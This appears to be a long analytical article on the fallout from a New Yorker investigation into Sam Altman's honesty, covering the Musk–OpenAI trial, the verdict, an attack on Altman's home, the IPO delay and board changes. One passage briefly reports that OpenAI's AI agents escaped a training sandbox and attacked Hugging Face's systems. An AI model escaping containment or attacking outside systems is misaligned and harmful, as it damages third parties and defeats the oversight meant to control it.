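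Murati's most important testimony was that Altman had misreported the lawyers' advice about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review. The New Yorker had covered this allegation at length, and *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* noted that it was now court testimony.

Reuters reported that she accused Altman of "creating chaos," while Bloomberg reported that she was describing Musk. Based on her other answers, she was much more likely describing Altman.

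Jurors also saw Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley on video. Toner said the pattern behind the firing "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She knew firsthand what Altman told the directors and what he left out, such as the launch of ChatGPT.

McCauley explained why those omissions mattered at OpenAI. When she joined the board in November 2018, she was "cautiously optimistic" about a nonprofit that could resist pressure from investors, but the arrangement needed the company's leaders to keep the directors informed. By 2023, she said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," according to Piedmont Exedra. She also spoke of a "toxic culture of lying," Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury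 Told*. She was partly passing on what senior staff had told the board, so this remark is weaker evidence than her account of her own doubts.

According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley also testified about Altman allegedly telling another director that she wanted Toner off the board. She did not hear him say this, though she knows whether she wanted Toner removed.

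### Other witnesses for Musk's side

Shivon Zilis, the former director who works for Musk's company Neuralink, was vaguer. When a lawyer asked if she had ever raised concerns about Altman internally, she said "there had been a couple of instances."

Rosie Campbell testified that OpenAI had become more interested in products than in research, but she did not accuse Altman of lying to her. She said she left after learning that the company would dissolve her team, AGI Readiness. She thought the mission would be difficult to achieve without that kind of work. Under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial products needed computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." Jan Leike, whose safety team had complained for months about a shortage of chips, would probably have disagreed.

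David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as a paid expert on nonprofits. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one. Schizer answered that no board could accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. He did not know whether this had happened. A board that can't rely on its chief executive's reports won't know when a more dangerous model has skipped its tests, so his answer matters mainly as a reply to people who think the incident was trivial because Turbo was harmless.

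Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case. When a lawyer for Microsoft asked him which part of its mission OpenAI lacked the money to pursue, he said only that OpenAI could have had more money if the board had done its job.

### Altman's cross-examination

Altman took the stand on May 12. Molo first asked, "Are you completely trustworthy?" and Altman said he believed so. Accounts of his next answer differ. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) says Altman told the jurors they should believe him, while WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports that he said it was up to them.

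When asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been times in his life when he did not, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He denied lying to advance his business interests. He said he did not think he had misled people he did business with, but he couldn't say what they thought. When Molo pointed out that such people had repeatedly called him a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that."

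That line made headlines, but it was not a concession. Anyone who had read a newspaper that month could have said the same, and almost any honest person would admit to having lied at some point.

Asked about the four main accusers, Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice. It is hard to believe that he was unaware of all of it, because he was a defendant and the testimony had been in the news for days. *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’*, by Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco, reports only that he said he was unaware of some specific accusations. Murati gave a specific account of the GPT-4 Turbo conversation under oath. Altman, the only other person there, answered with a general denial, and press accounts of his testimony don't include his own version of the conversation.

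Altman would not concede that the board had fired him for lying. He blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and when Molo kept returning to the board's phrase "consistently candid," he said, "I do have doubts that was the full reason." That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own statement, in its summary of the WilmerHale review, that the board's announcement had accurately recounted its reasons. The jurors could not compare the two because the judge had excluded the review at Musk's request.

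Molo also asked whether Altman tells people things he thinks they want to hear, "whether they're true or not." Farrow had come to a similar view of Altman. Altman came closest to illustrating it when he explained an old text to Musk. Musk had called Microsoft's $10 billion investment of 2023 a "bait and switch," and Altman had replied, "I agree it feels bad." He testified that he had simply been trying to calm Musk down.

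Altman's text sympathized with an angry man, as many people would have done, and it wasn't a lie. But Musk could easily have read it as agreement, and by Altman's account, he chose his words for their effect on Musk. In the same exchange, Altman offered Musk shares in the for-profit company. Molo called the offer a bribe, over an objection.

### His shares, his investments and an old message

Molo also accused Altman of misleading the US Senate. Altman testified there in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but he confirmed at the trial that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, which invested in the company. Senators who heard "no equity" would have assumed that he had no financial stake of any kind, though his defenders can say that he owned no OpenAI shares himself, which is how he usually puts it now. How much this matters depends partly on the size of his interest, which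 the reports of his testimony don't give. The directors had made a similar complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which Altman owned without telling them.

The evidence on Altman's other investments is more favorable to him. Musk's lawyers went through OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has a stake, including Stripe, Helion and the chip maker Cerebras, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman said he had disclosed his conflicts and stayed out of decisions where appropriate. He did so when the board considered the Helion contract.

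One of Molo's exhibits was a message that Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Altman during the founders' negotiations in September 2017. According to The Mendocino Voice, they told him they did not "trust his judgments" during those talks. They also asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it affect your political goals?" Altman explained that he had been thinking of running for governor of California.

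This message predates the Y Combinator partners' complaints of 2018 and Dario Amodei's 2019 notes, so it can't have come from later gossip. Brockman has also been Altman's closest ally at OpenAI, so he is unlikely to have invented doubts about Altman. However, the two men questioned Altman's judgment and motives but did not accuse him of lying. They were also arguing with him over who would run the company.

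Molo also tried to catch Altman in a new lie. Altman had just testified that Musk wanted to fold OpenAI into Tesla. Molo said this contradicted Altman's deposition, in which he had been unsure about it. Lopatto (2026), covering the trial live for The Verge, wrote that Altman asked to see the top of the deposition for context and Molo refused. She doubted that Molo was using his time well. Altman's testimony about Tesla was probably true in substance, since several accounts of Musk's departure say he proposed the merger.

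Altman was least convincing about who supervises him. He sits on the board that chooses the chief executive, and Molo asked whether he would ever fire himself. "I have no current plans to do so," he joked, but he had once told the public that the board's power to fire him was important.

Molo also brought up the New Yorker article, which he said "basically calls you dishonest." OpenAI's lawyers objected and the judge made him move on. At another point, after he listed several more people and government bodies that he thought Altman had lied to, she reminded the jurors that "lawyers' questions are not evidence." WIRED reported that Molo also put accusations by Dario and Daniela Amodei to Altman, but press accounts of the trial don't list either of them as a witness, so the same caution applies. OpenAI's lawyers later complained in a brief about "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations," Tech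 Brew reported.

### Musk did worse on the stand

Musk testified for three days, and OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, gave him a harder time than Molo gave Altman. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* says that Musk repeatedly appeared dishonest when Savitt showed him documents that contradicted his testimony. Savitt also confronted him about having called OpenAI's safety team "jackasses." Musk admitted that he did not know what safety cards were, though his own AI company issues them. He testified that he never loses his temper and then raised his voice at Savitt. The Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he complained the questions were "designed to trick me essentially."

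Other testimony also hurt Musk. Satya Nadella said Musk had never told him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment made to Musk. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported that jurors heard Musk lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development. Altman recalled a "hair-raising" moment when the founders asked what would happen to OpenAI if Musk died while he controlled it, and Musk suggested that it might pass to his children.

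Lopatto wrote that Altman answered insulting questions mildly, whereas Musk was ready to fight over anything. Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) found that Altman seemed jittery at first but soon steadied himself. His composure probably helped him with the jury, but it is poor evidence of honesty, because his critics say that he is calm and likeable and that they believed him.

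Musk's bad performance doesn't discredit the testimony against Altman either, because the main accusers weren't there to help Musk. Sutskever told the same jury that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me." His testimony against Altman is easier to believe than if he had criticized only Altman, with whom he had fallen out.

### How the article's claims fared

The trial tested only some of the allegations in the New Yorker article and the documents behind it.

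| Allegation | What happened at the trial |
|---|---|
| Sutskever accused Altman of a pattern of lying | Supported. Sutskever confirmed that he wrote this to the board |
| Altman told Murati that lawyers had excused GPT-4 Turbo from safety review | Supported by Murati, who heard him say it. Altman denied deceiving the board but gave no reported version of this conversation |
| Altman set executives against one another | Supported by Murati and Sutskever |
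| Altman invented McCauley's opinion about Toner | Partly supported by McCauley, who was not there when he allegedly did it |
| GPT-4 Turbo came out without a safety review | Disputed. Toner said there was no review, but Murati said she made sure there was one |
| Altman denied that Microsoft could veto a merger | An exhibit confirms the veto. No reported testimony about the denial |
| Y Combinator forced Altman out | No reported testimony from anyone who took part |
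| WilmerHale wrote no report | The judge excluded the review |
| The countries plan, the Amodeis' alleged coup and the 20 percent computing pledge | No reported testimony |

An allegation's absence from the trial is weak evidence about whether it is true. The judge did not want the case to become a debate about the dangers of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). That left little room for questions about computing power for alignment research. Musk's lawyers also had good reason not to raise the countries plan, because people at OpenAI discussed it in 2017, when Musk was the company's co-chair and biggest donor.

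Testifying under oath made the accusers more believable, but there were no more of them than before. Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had all told much the same stories earlier, to the board, to reporters or in depositions. Sutskever's evidence still came mostly from Murati. The main evidence the trial added beyond this group's complaints was the 2017 message, but Sutskever was one of its two authors.

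### The verdict of May 18

The nine jurors began deliberating on Monday morning, May 18, after 11 days of testimony and arguments. They took less than two hours to agree unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

The jury's verdict was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have reached a different conclusion. She adopted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

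The statute of limitations, or deadline for suing, was three years in this case, according to Goldman. Musk filed his federal suit on August 5, 2024, so any claim he had reason to bring before August 2021 was too late. OpenAI argued that any harm he alleged had occurred before 2021, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI had announced its capped-profit company in March 2019 and Microsoft's first investment that July. Musk's side also challenged the $10 billion deal of 2023 and the 2025 restructuring, which were recent enough, but the jurors evidently thought he had had reason to sue long before either.

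The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, The Decoder (2026) reported, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed a charity. Neither they nor the judge decided whether Altman is honest. A juror could have voted for this verdict whether they thought he lied constantly or believed every word he said, because OpenAI had announced its for-profit company publicly, regardless of what he told Musk in private.

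Altman testified that he had kept Musk informed of OpenAI's plans until Musk started xAI, which Molo disputed. If the jurors had thought that Altman hid the important facts, they might have excused Musk's delay in suing. Their verdict therefore fits Altman's account of what Musk knew somewhat better than Musk's, but it is very weak support for Altman because Musk could have learned enough from OpenAI's own announcements.

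### The appeal

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. He complained that the judge had given people a "free license to loot charities" if they kept it secret for a few years, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. He was right that nobody had ruled on the merits. His claim about secrecy is less convincing, because the jurors sided with OpenAI on the ground that he could have sued years earlier.

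His prospects on appeal looked poor. The judge warned that the timing was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, said in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long* that successful challenges to such findings are very rare because the rule is usually clear.

By early December 2026, no ruling on an appeal by Musk had been publicly reported, and it was unclear whether he had filed one. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covers a July appeal to the Ninth Circuit in a different case, in which Musk's company accused OpenAI of taking its trade secrets. If Musk wins an appeal over the deadline, a court might have to consider the charity claims after all, and Altman could have to answer Molo's questions again.

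## What followed for Altman and OpenAI

In the eight months after the article came out, Musk's lawsuit went to trial, somebody firebombed Altman's house, OpenAI postponed its IPO, new directors joined its boards, and several government bodies began asking questions. The trial would have happened without the article, and the same is probably true of much of the rest. Altman suggested that the article had something to do with the firebombing, but most of the other events have no known connection to the article except that they came afterwards.

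### First reactions

OpenAI dismissed the article, saying that much of it revisited old events through "anonymous claims and selective anecdotes" from people with "clear agendas," according to PetaPixel's *Investigation Raises Serious Concerns Over Sam Altman’s Trustworthiness* (2026). Each objection has some truth, since Hagey and Hao had already told much of the story, many of the sources are unnamed, and Amodei, Sutskever and Murati all run competing companies. But old accusations can still be true, and OpenAI did not point to a factual error in the part of its statement that PetaPixel quoted.

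Before publication, the reporters asked Altman whether running an AI company came with "an elevated requirement of integrity." According to the article, he used to answer this question with a clear yes. This time, in a passage that thezvi quotes, he said that a lot of businesses could have a huge impact, good and bad. He later sent the reporters a statement saying that the job "demands a heightened level of integrity," which is closer to what he told OpenAI's early researchers when he recruited them.

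Commentators mostly kept their existing views of Altman. Marcus, who had long argued that people should not trust Altman, thought Farrow and Marantz had made the case "significantly more strongly." One of Altman's defenders, in the blog post *Sam Altman profile misses the mark* (2026), called the article "essentially just a rehashing" of the old board's complaint about candor. The writer had seen nothing to suggest that their own essay on Altman from a year earlier was wrong, and wished the reporters had looked at how AI will affect the economy instead of "personality quirks and office drama." thezvi, who was already sure that the answer to the headline's question was no, found the article mostly fair. These reactions don't show how readers without a settled opinion responded.

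### The policy paper

On the day the article came out, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a 13-page paper on preparing for superintelligence. The company's global affairs team proposed a public wealth fund, shorter working weeks, higher taxes on capital gains and corporate profits, audits of AI systems, a system for reporting incidents, and plans for containing a dangerous model after its release. Altman compared the ideas to the New Deal (Goldman, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, 2026).

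Marcus suspected that the paper was a distraction, because he thinks Altman turns to hype whenever he is in trouble. But he meant trouble with OpenAI's finances, not the New Yorker article. The Information had just reported that Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, had doubts about its finances. Goldman and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026) mentioned the paper and the article together without claiming that one had prompted the other.

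OpenAI can't have written the paper in response to the published article, because the work would have taken more than a morning. Adrien Ecoffet, an OpenAI researcher, said in a post quoted by thezvi that he had led a group of researchers who suggested many of the proposals and commented on all of them. OpenAI could still have chosen the release date with the article in mind, and the same is true of the Safety Fellowship it announced that day.

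The better criticism was that OpenAI's political spending contradicted the paper. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Goldman that the paper was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier documents and that he liked its ideas about audits and incident reports. But he also pointed out that Leading the Future, a political fund whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was working against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written New York's AI safety law. A politician who adopted the paper's ideas could therefore face opposition funded by Brockman.

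Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism." He meant that changes this large need years of hard political work, which OpenAI showed little sign of doing. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, had heard most of the ideas before and still had her handwritten notes from nine Senate forums on AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, connected the paper to pressure from the coming IPO.

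In a post that thezvi quotes, Calvin asked OpenAI to prove him wrong by taking "costly actions." The company has since taken some steps in that direction. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a training sandbox and attacked Hugging Face's systems. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that critics of the company published in October 2026, OpenAI afterwards disclosed several other safety incidents and urged California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law, SB 53, with shutdown controls and independent audits. Calvin had accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine the same law while legislators were debating it. The Hugging Face incident explains the change much better than the New Yorker article does. A company also gives up less by asking for stricter rules when its own failure has already made them more likely.

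### The attack on Altman's home

At 3:45 a.m. on Friday, April 10, four days after the article came out, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It bounced off, security staff put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters that morning. Federal officials allege that he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document in which he wrote that he planned to kill Altman, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). San Francisco's district attorney said the suspect would also face state charges, including attempted murder.

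The motive investigators described concerned the dangers of AI, not Altman's honesty. According to the federal complaint, the document referred to humanity's "impending extinction" by AI and appeared to list the names of other AI chief executives. A Substack account in the suspect's name had posted about the risks of AI in the preceding months, although the FBI said it still had work to do on that material. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, said he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that none contained an explicit call to violence, but that one had been flagged as "ambiguous."

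His interest in the subject therefore began long before the article. He may have read the article, and it may have affected when he acted or whom he chose. But nothing in the complaint, as the press described it, suggests that he read it, and a list of other executives suggests a grievance against the whole industry. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), an Associated Press story, noted only that the attack came days after the article.

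There was also gunfire that weekend, and accounts of it conflict. *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counted it as a second attack on the house, while Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* described a shooting near the property and said OpenAI considered the shooting unrelated. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributed only the firebombing to hatred of AI.

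Altman published a blog post on Friday afternoon with a photograph of his husband and their child, which he hoped might "dissuade the next person." He wrote that there had been "an incendiary article about me a few days ago" and that he had brushed aside someone's warning that it made things more dangerous for him. Now he was awake in the middle of the night "and pissed," and thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives," according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*.

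NonZero Newsletter fairly read this as suggesting that the article had helped cause the attack. Mother Jones' *After the attack on Sam Altman’s home* (2026) went further, concluding that Altman thinks such reporting is intentionally dishonest and leads to violence. Altman didn't call the article dishonest in the passages these outlets quoted, and some loose reasoning is forgivable hours after someone tried to burn down his house. Still, he made a serious suggestion about two journalists without offering evidence that the attacker had read their work.

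Others in the industry blamed "doomers," who warn that AI could destroy humanity. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible," according to om.co's *Eat your words* (2026). Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the doomers should look at "what they have helped incite." This explanation fits the alleged motive better than Altman's suggestion does, but it is awkward for him because, as Platformer noted, in 2015 he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." It would be about as unfair to blame the attack on groups that share this view as to blame it on him. One of those groups, the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

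The Verge released its interview with Farrow after the attacks, but Farrow and the host recorded it before they knew how serious the attacks were, so they don't discuss them directly. The host added a note saying that violence of any kind is unacceptable, but that isn't evidence of how Farrow or Marantz would answer Altman.

The rest of the blog post is the closest Altman has come to publicly addressing the substance of the article. He wrote that his aversion to conflict had caused "great pain" for him and the company, and that he had handled himself badly in the dispute with the old board. He apologized to people he had hurt and described himself as a flawed person "trying to get a little better each year."

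Farrow also thinks a dislike of conflict explains much about Altman. But in the passages TheWrap quoted, Altman did not admit to saying anything untrue, which is what the directors had complained about. After firing him, they pressed him on a call to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call remember him answering, "I can't change my personality," according to a passage that thezvi quotes, though by 2026 he thought he could improve it.

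Altman also compared the struggle to control AI to the Ring of Power in Tolkien's novels. His solution was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring," The Decoder reported. He wanted the democratic process to remain more powerful than companies. Platformer agreed with that view but doubted that OpenAI acted on it. The company had lobbied against an earlier California safety bill, SB 1047, and had recently backed an Illinois bill that would protect AI developers from liability for serious harm if they published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally.

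### Why OpenAI did not go public in 2026

OpenAI's plans for an IPO changed several times between April and September.

- **Early April:** The Information reported that Altman wanted to go public as soon as the fourth quarter of 2026. Friar thought the company would not be ready that year. It was committing to spend $600 billion over five years, and she was not convinced that its revenue would grow fast enough to pay for this, according to Gizmodo's summary.
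- **June:** OpenAI filed its confidential paperwork and said it might be a while before it listed.
- **Late June:** Bloomberg reported that the company was considering 2027. Altman had reportedly rejected an earlier listing at a lower price because he was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13 percent.
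- **September 11:** Altman told Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, that "given everything happening with safety," it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public." When she pressed him on the year, he said, "I would say not 2026." This was the first on-the-record confirmation, according to Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*.

Safety cannot explain the delay that Bloomberg reported in June. According to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026), Altman was referring to the alarm that followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon quit Anthropic in September and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The earlier Hugging Face incident did not become public until July. If the June reports were right,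 OpenAI was already considering waiting for a better price, and safety later became either an additional reason or a more presentable one.

The two explanations are compatible. Altman's reported target was about 17 percent above investors' $852 billion valuation of OpenAI in March, and a public scare about runaway AI would make the higher valuation harder to get. A listed company also has to explain its results to shareholders every quarter, which is awkward if it may need to pause its most valuable work. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August. Waiting also carried a financial risk, because part of Amazon's promised investment might not arrive until OpenAI went public.

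Anthropic, however, went ahead with its own IPO that autumn, even though Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, not OpenAI. Garfinkle took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether it was "easier to talk about apocalyptic fears of the future than concerns of the present." One present concern was whether OpenAI could afford its commitments, which Friar had reportedly doubted in April. Altman did not mention her doubts in the answers that Garfinkle and Estrada quoted.

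Altman told Shontell that OpenAI felt no pressure to go public and had long said it was in no hurry. The company said something similar in June, but his account is hard to reconcile with the report that he had wanted OpenAI to list before the end of the year. That report relied on unnamed sources, so the contradiction is not proven. Neither explanation for the delay involves the New Yorker article.

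### The boards and the agreement with California

OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in October 2025, more than five months before the article came out. Bonta agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring, and in return OpenAI accepted conditions on how the OpenAI Foundation would supervise the business. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the Foundation had to give its safety committee proper staff and resources. It also had a year to appoint a second director who did not sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter was the only such director at the time.

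In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On September 9 it met the condition by appointing Paul Christiano, a researcher with a background in AI safety, to the Foundation's board alone. The critics say OpenAI acted at the last minute, and they suspect a public relations move because the appointment came amid an uproar over the company's safety practices. "Last minute" is harsh, since OpenAI made the appointment weeks before the deadline. OpenAI also deserves some credit for its choice, because the condition, as the critics describe it, did not require someone who worries about dangerous AI. The critics do not attribute the appointment to the New Yorker article.

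Christiano's vote will not change much by itself. The Foundation has 11 directors, and nine of them also sit on the company's board. The Foundation's strongest power is to replace the company's directors, so those nine would vote on whether to remove themselves. If a simple majority decides, Christiano and Kolter would need four of the nine to join them, whereas in 2023 the three outside directors needed only Sutskever's vote to remove Altman.

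Directors who sit on both boards aren't necessarily allies of Altman. Adam D'Angelo, one of the nine, voted to fire him in 2023. But these directors have a duty to the Foundation's mission while also helping to run a company whose investors want a return. The critics concluded that OpenAI had met the agreement's minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent."

Their other main complaint is about money. Citing evidence from Musk's lawsuit, they write that Altman holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including roughly $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion. About two months after the agreement with Bonta, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, runs Sierra, another OpenAI partner.

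The critics call this "a pattern of self-dealing," but the evidence they cite doesn't fully support that claim. Owning part of a supplier is a conflict of interest, but it becomes self-dealing only if the owner uses his position to benefit himself. Altman testified that he disclosed his interests and stayed out of decisions where appropriate. Those steps protect OpenAI less when several of its leaders own shares in the same supplier, because someone without a stake has to judge the contract.

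The site also repeats the complaint that OpenAI's mission statement leaves out safety. More seriously, it says OpenAI dissolved a fourth safety group, its Preparedness team, right before the Hugging Face incident.

Some board members told Farrow and Marantz that questions about WilmerHale's review could create "a need for another investigation," according to thezvi's excerpts from the article. No new investigation of Altman's conduct had become public by early December.

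### Inquiries and departures

The critics list four official actions that followed in 2026.

| Who acted | Subject |
|---|---|
| House Oversight Committee, in May | Altman's business dealings |
| Ten state attorneys general, in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission | The same dealings, ahead of an IPO |
| California's attorney general, by September | The Hugging Face incident |
| Federal Trade Commission, in October | Safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic |

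The California and federal inquiries have obvious causes of their own, and the Federal Trade Commission's also covers Anthropic, so neither looks like a response to an article about Altman's character. The two inquiries into his investments are more closely related to the article, because Farrow and Marantz had reported accusations that he concealed some of his financial interests. But the critics mention these inquiries alongside evidence from Musk's lawsuit, and NonZero Newsletter noted that The Wall Street Journal published its own article on Altman's conflicts of interest about a week after the New Yorker investigation. The New Yorker may have helped draw attention to the subject, but there is no public evidence that it prompted either inquiry.

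Investors do not appear to have made any public demand over the article, such as asking OpenAI to replace its chief executive, although several had told Farrow privately that they should have worried more in 2023.

According to SiliconANGLE, Farrow and Marantz reported that "several executives connected" to OpenAI had floated Fidji Simo as a successor to Altman. Simo had joined the board in 2024 and later became one of the company's top executives. She had left by mid-August, while Altman was still at the company.

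Capital's *Plecări în lanț de la Open AI înainte de listarea la bursă*, citing CNBC, reported that two others resigned that month. Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, left after eight years to start something new. Two days later, Denise Dresser, the head of revenue, announced her departure. She had joined only the previous December and had written the April memo accusing Anthropic of building its story on fear.

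Losing three senior executives before an IPO worries investors whatever the reason, and Capital wrote that the departures put more pressure on Altman and Brockman. It also listed investors' concerns, including competition from Google and Anthropic and the spread of cheaper models. No public evidence connects any of the three departures with the article.

### Altman in December 2026

Altman was still OpenAI's chief executive at the start of December, and the critics' October report also listed him as a director. In August, he and the company's other leaders gave extensive interviews for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026). In September, he told Fortune "You get used to anything" when discussing the strain of the job.

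On December 1, Altman appeared on stage with Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, at Amazon's annual cloud conference (Moore, 2026, *The rate of change has really been astonishing*). Nine months earlier, Microsoft had considered suing over OpenAI's deal with Amazon. Altman spoke of a "new renaissance" and said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe and would help discover new science, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).
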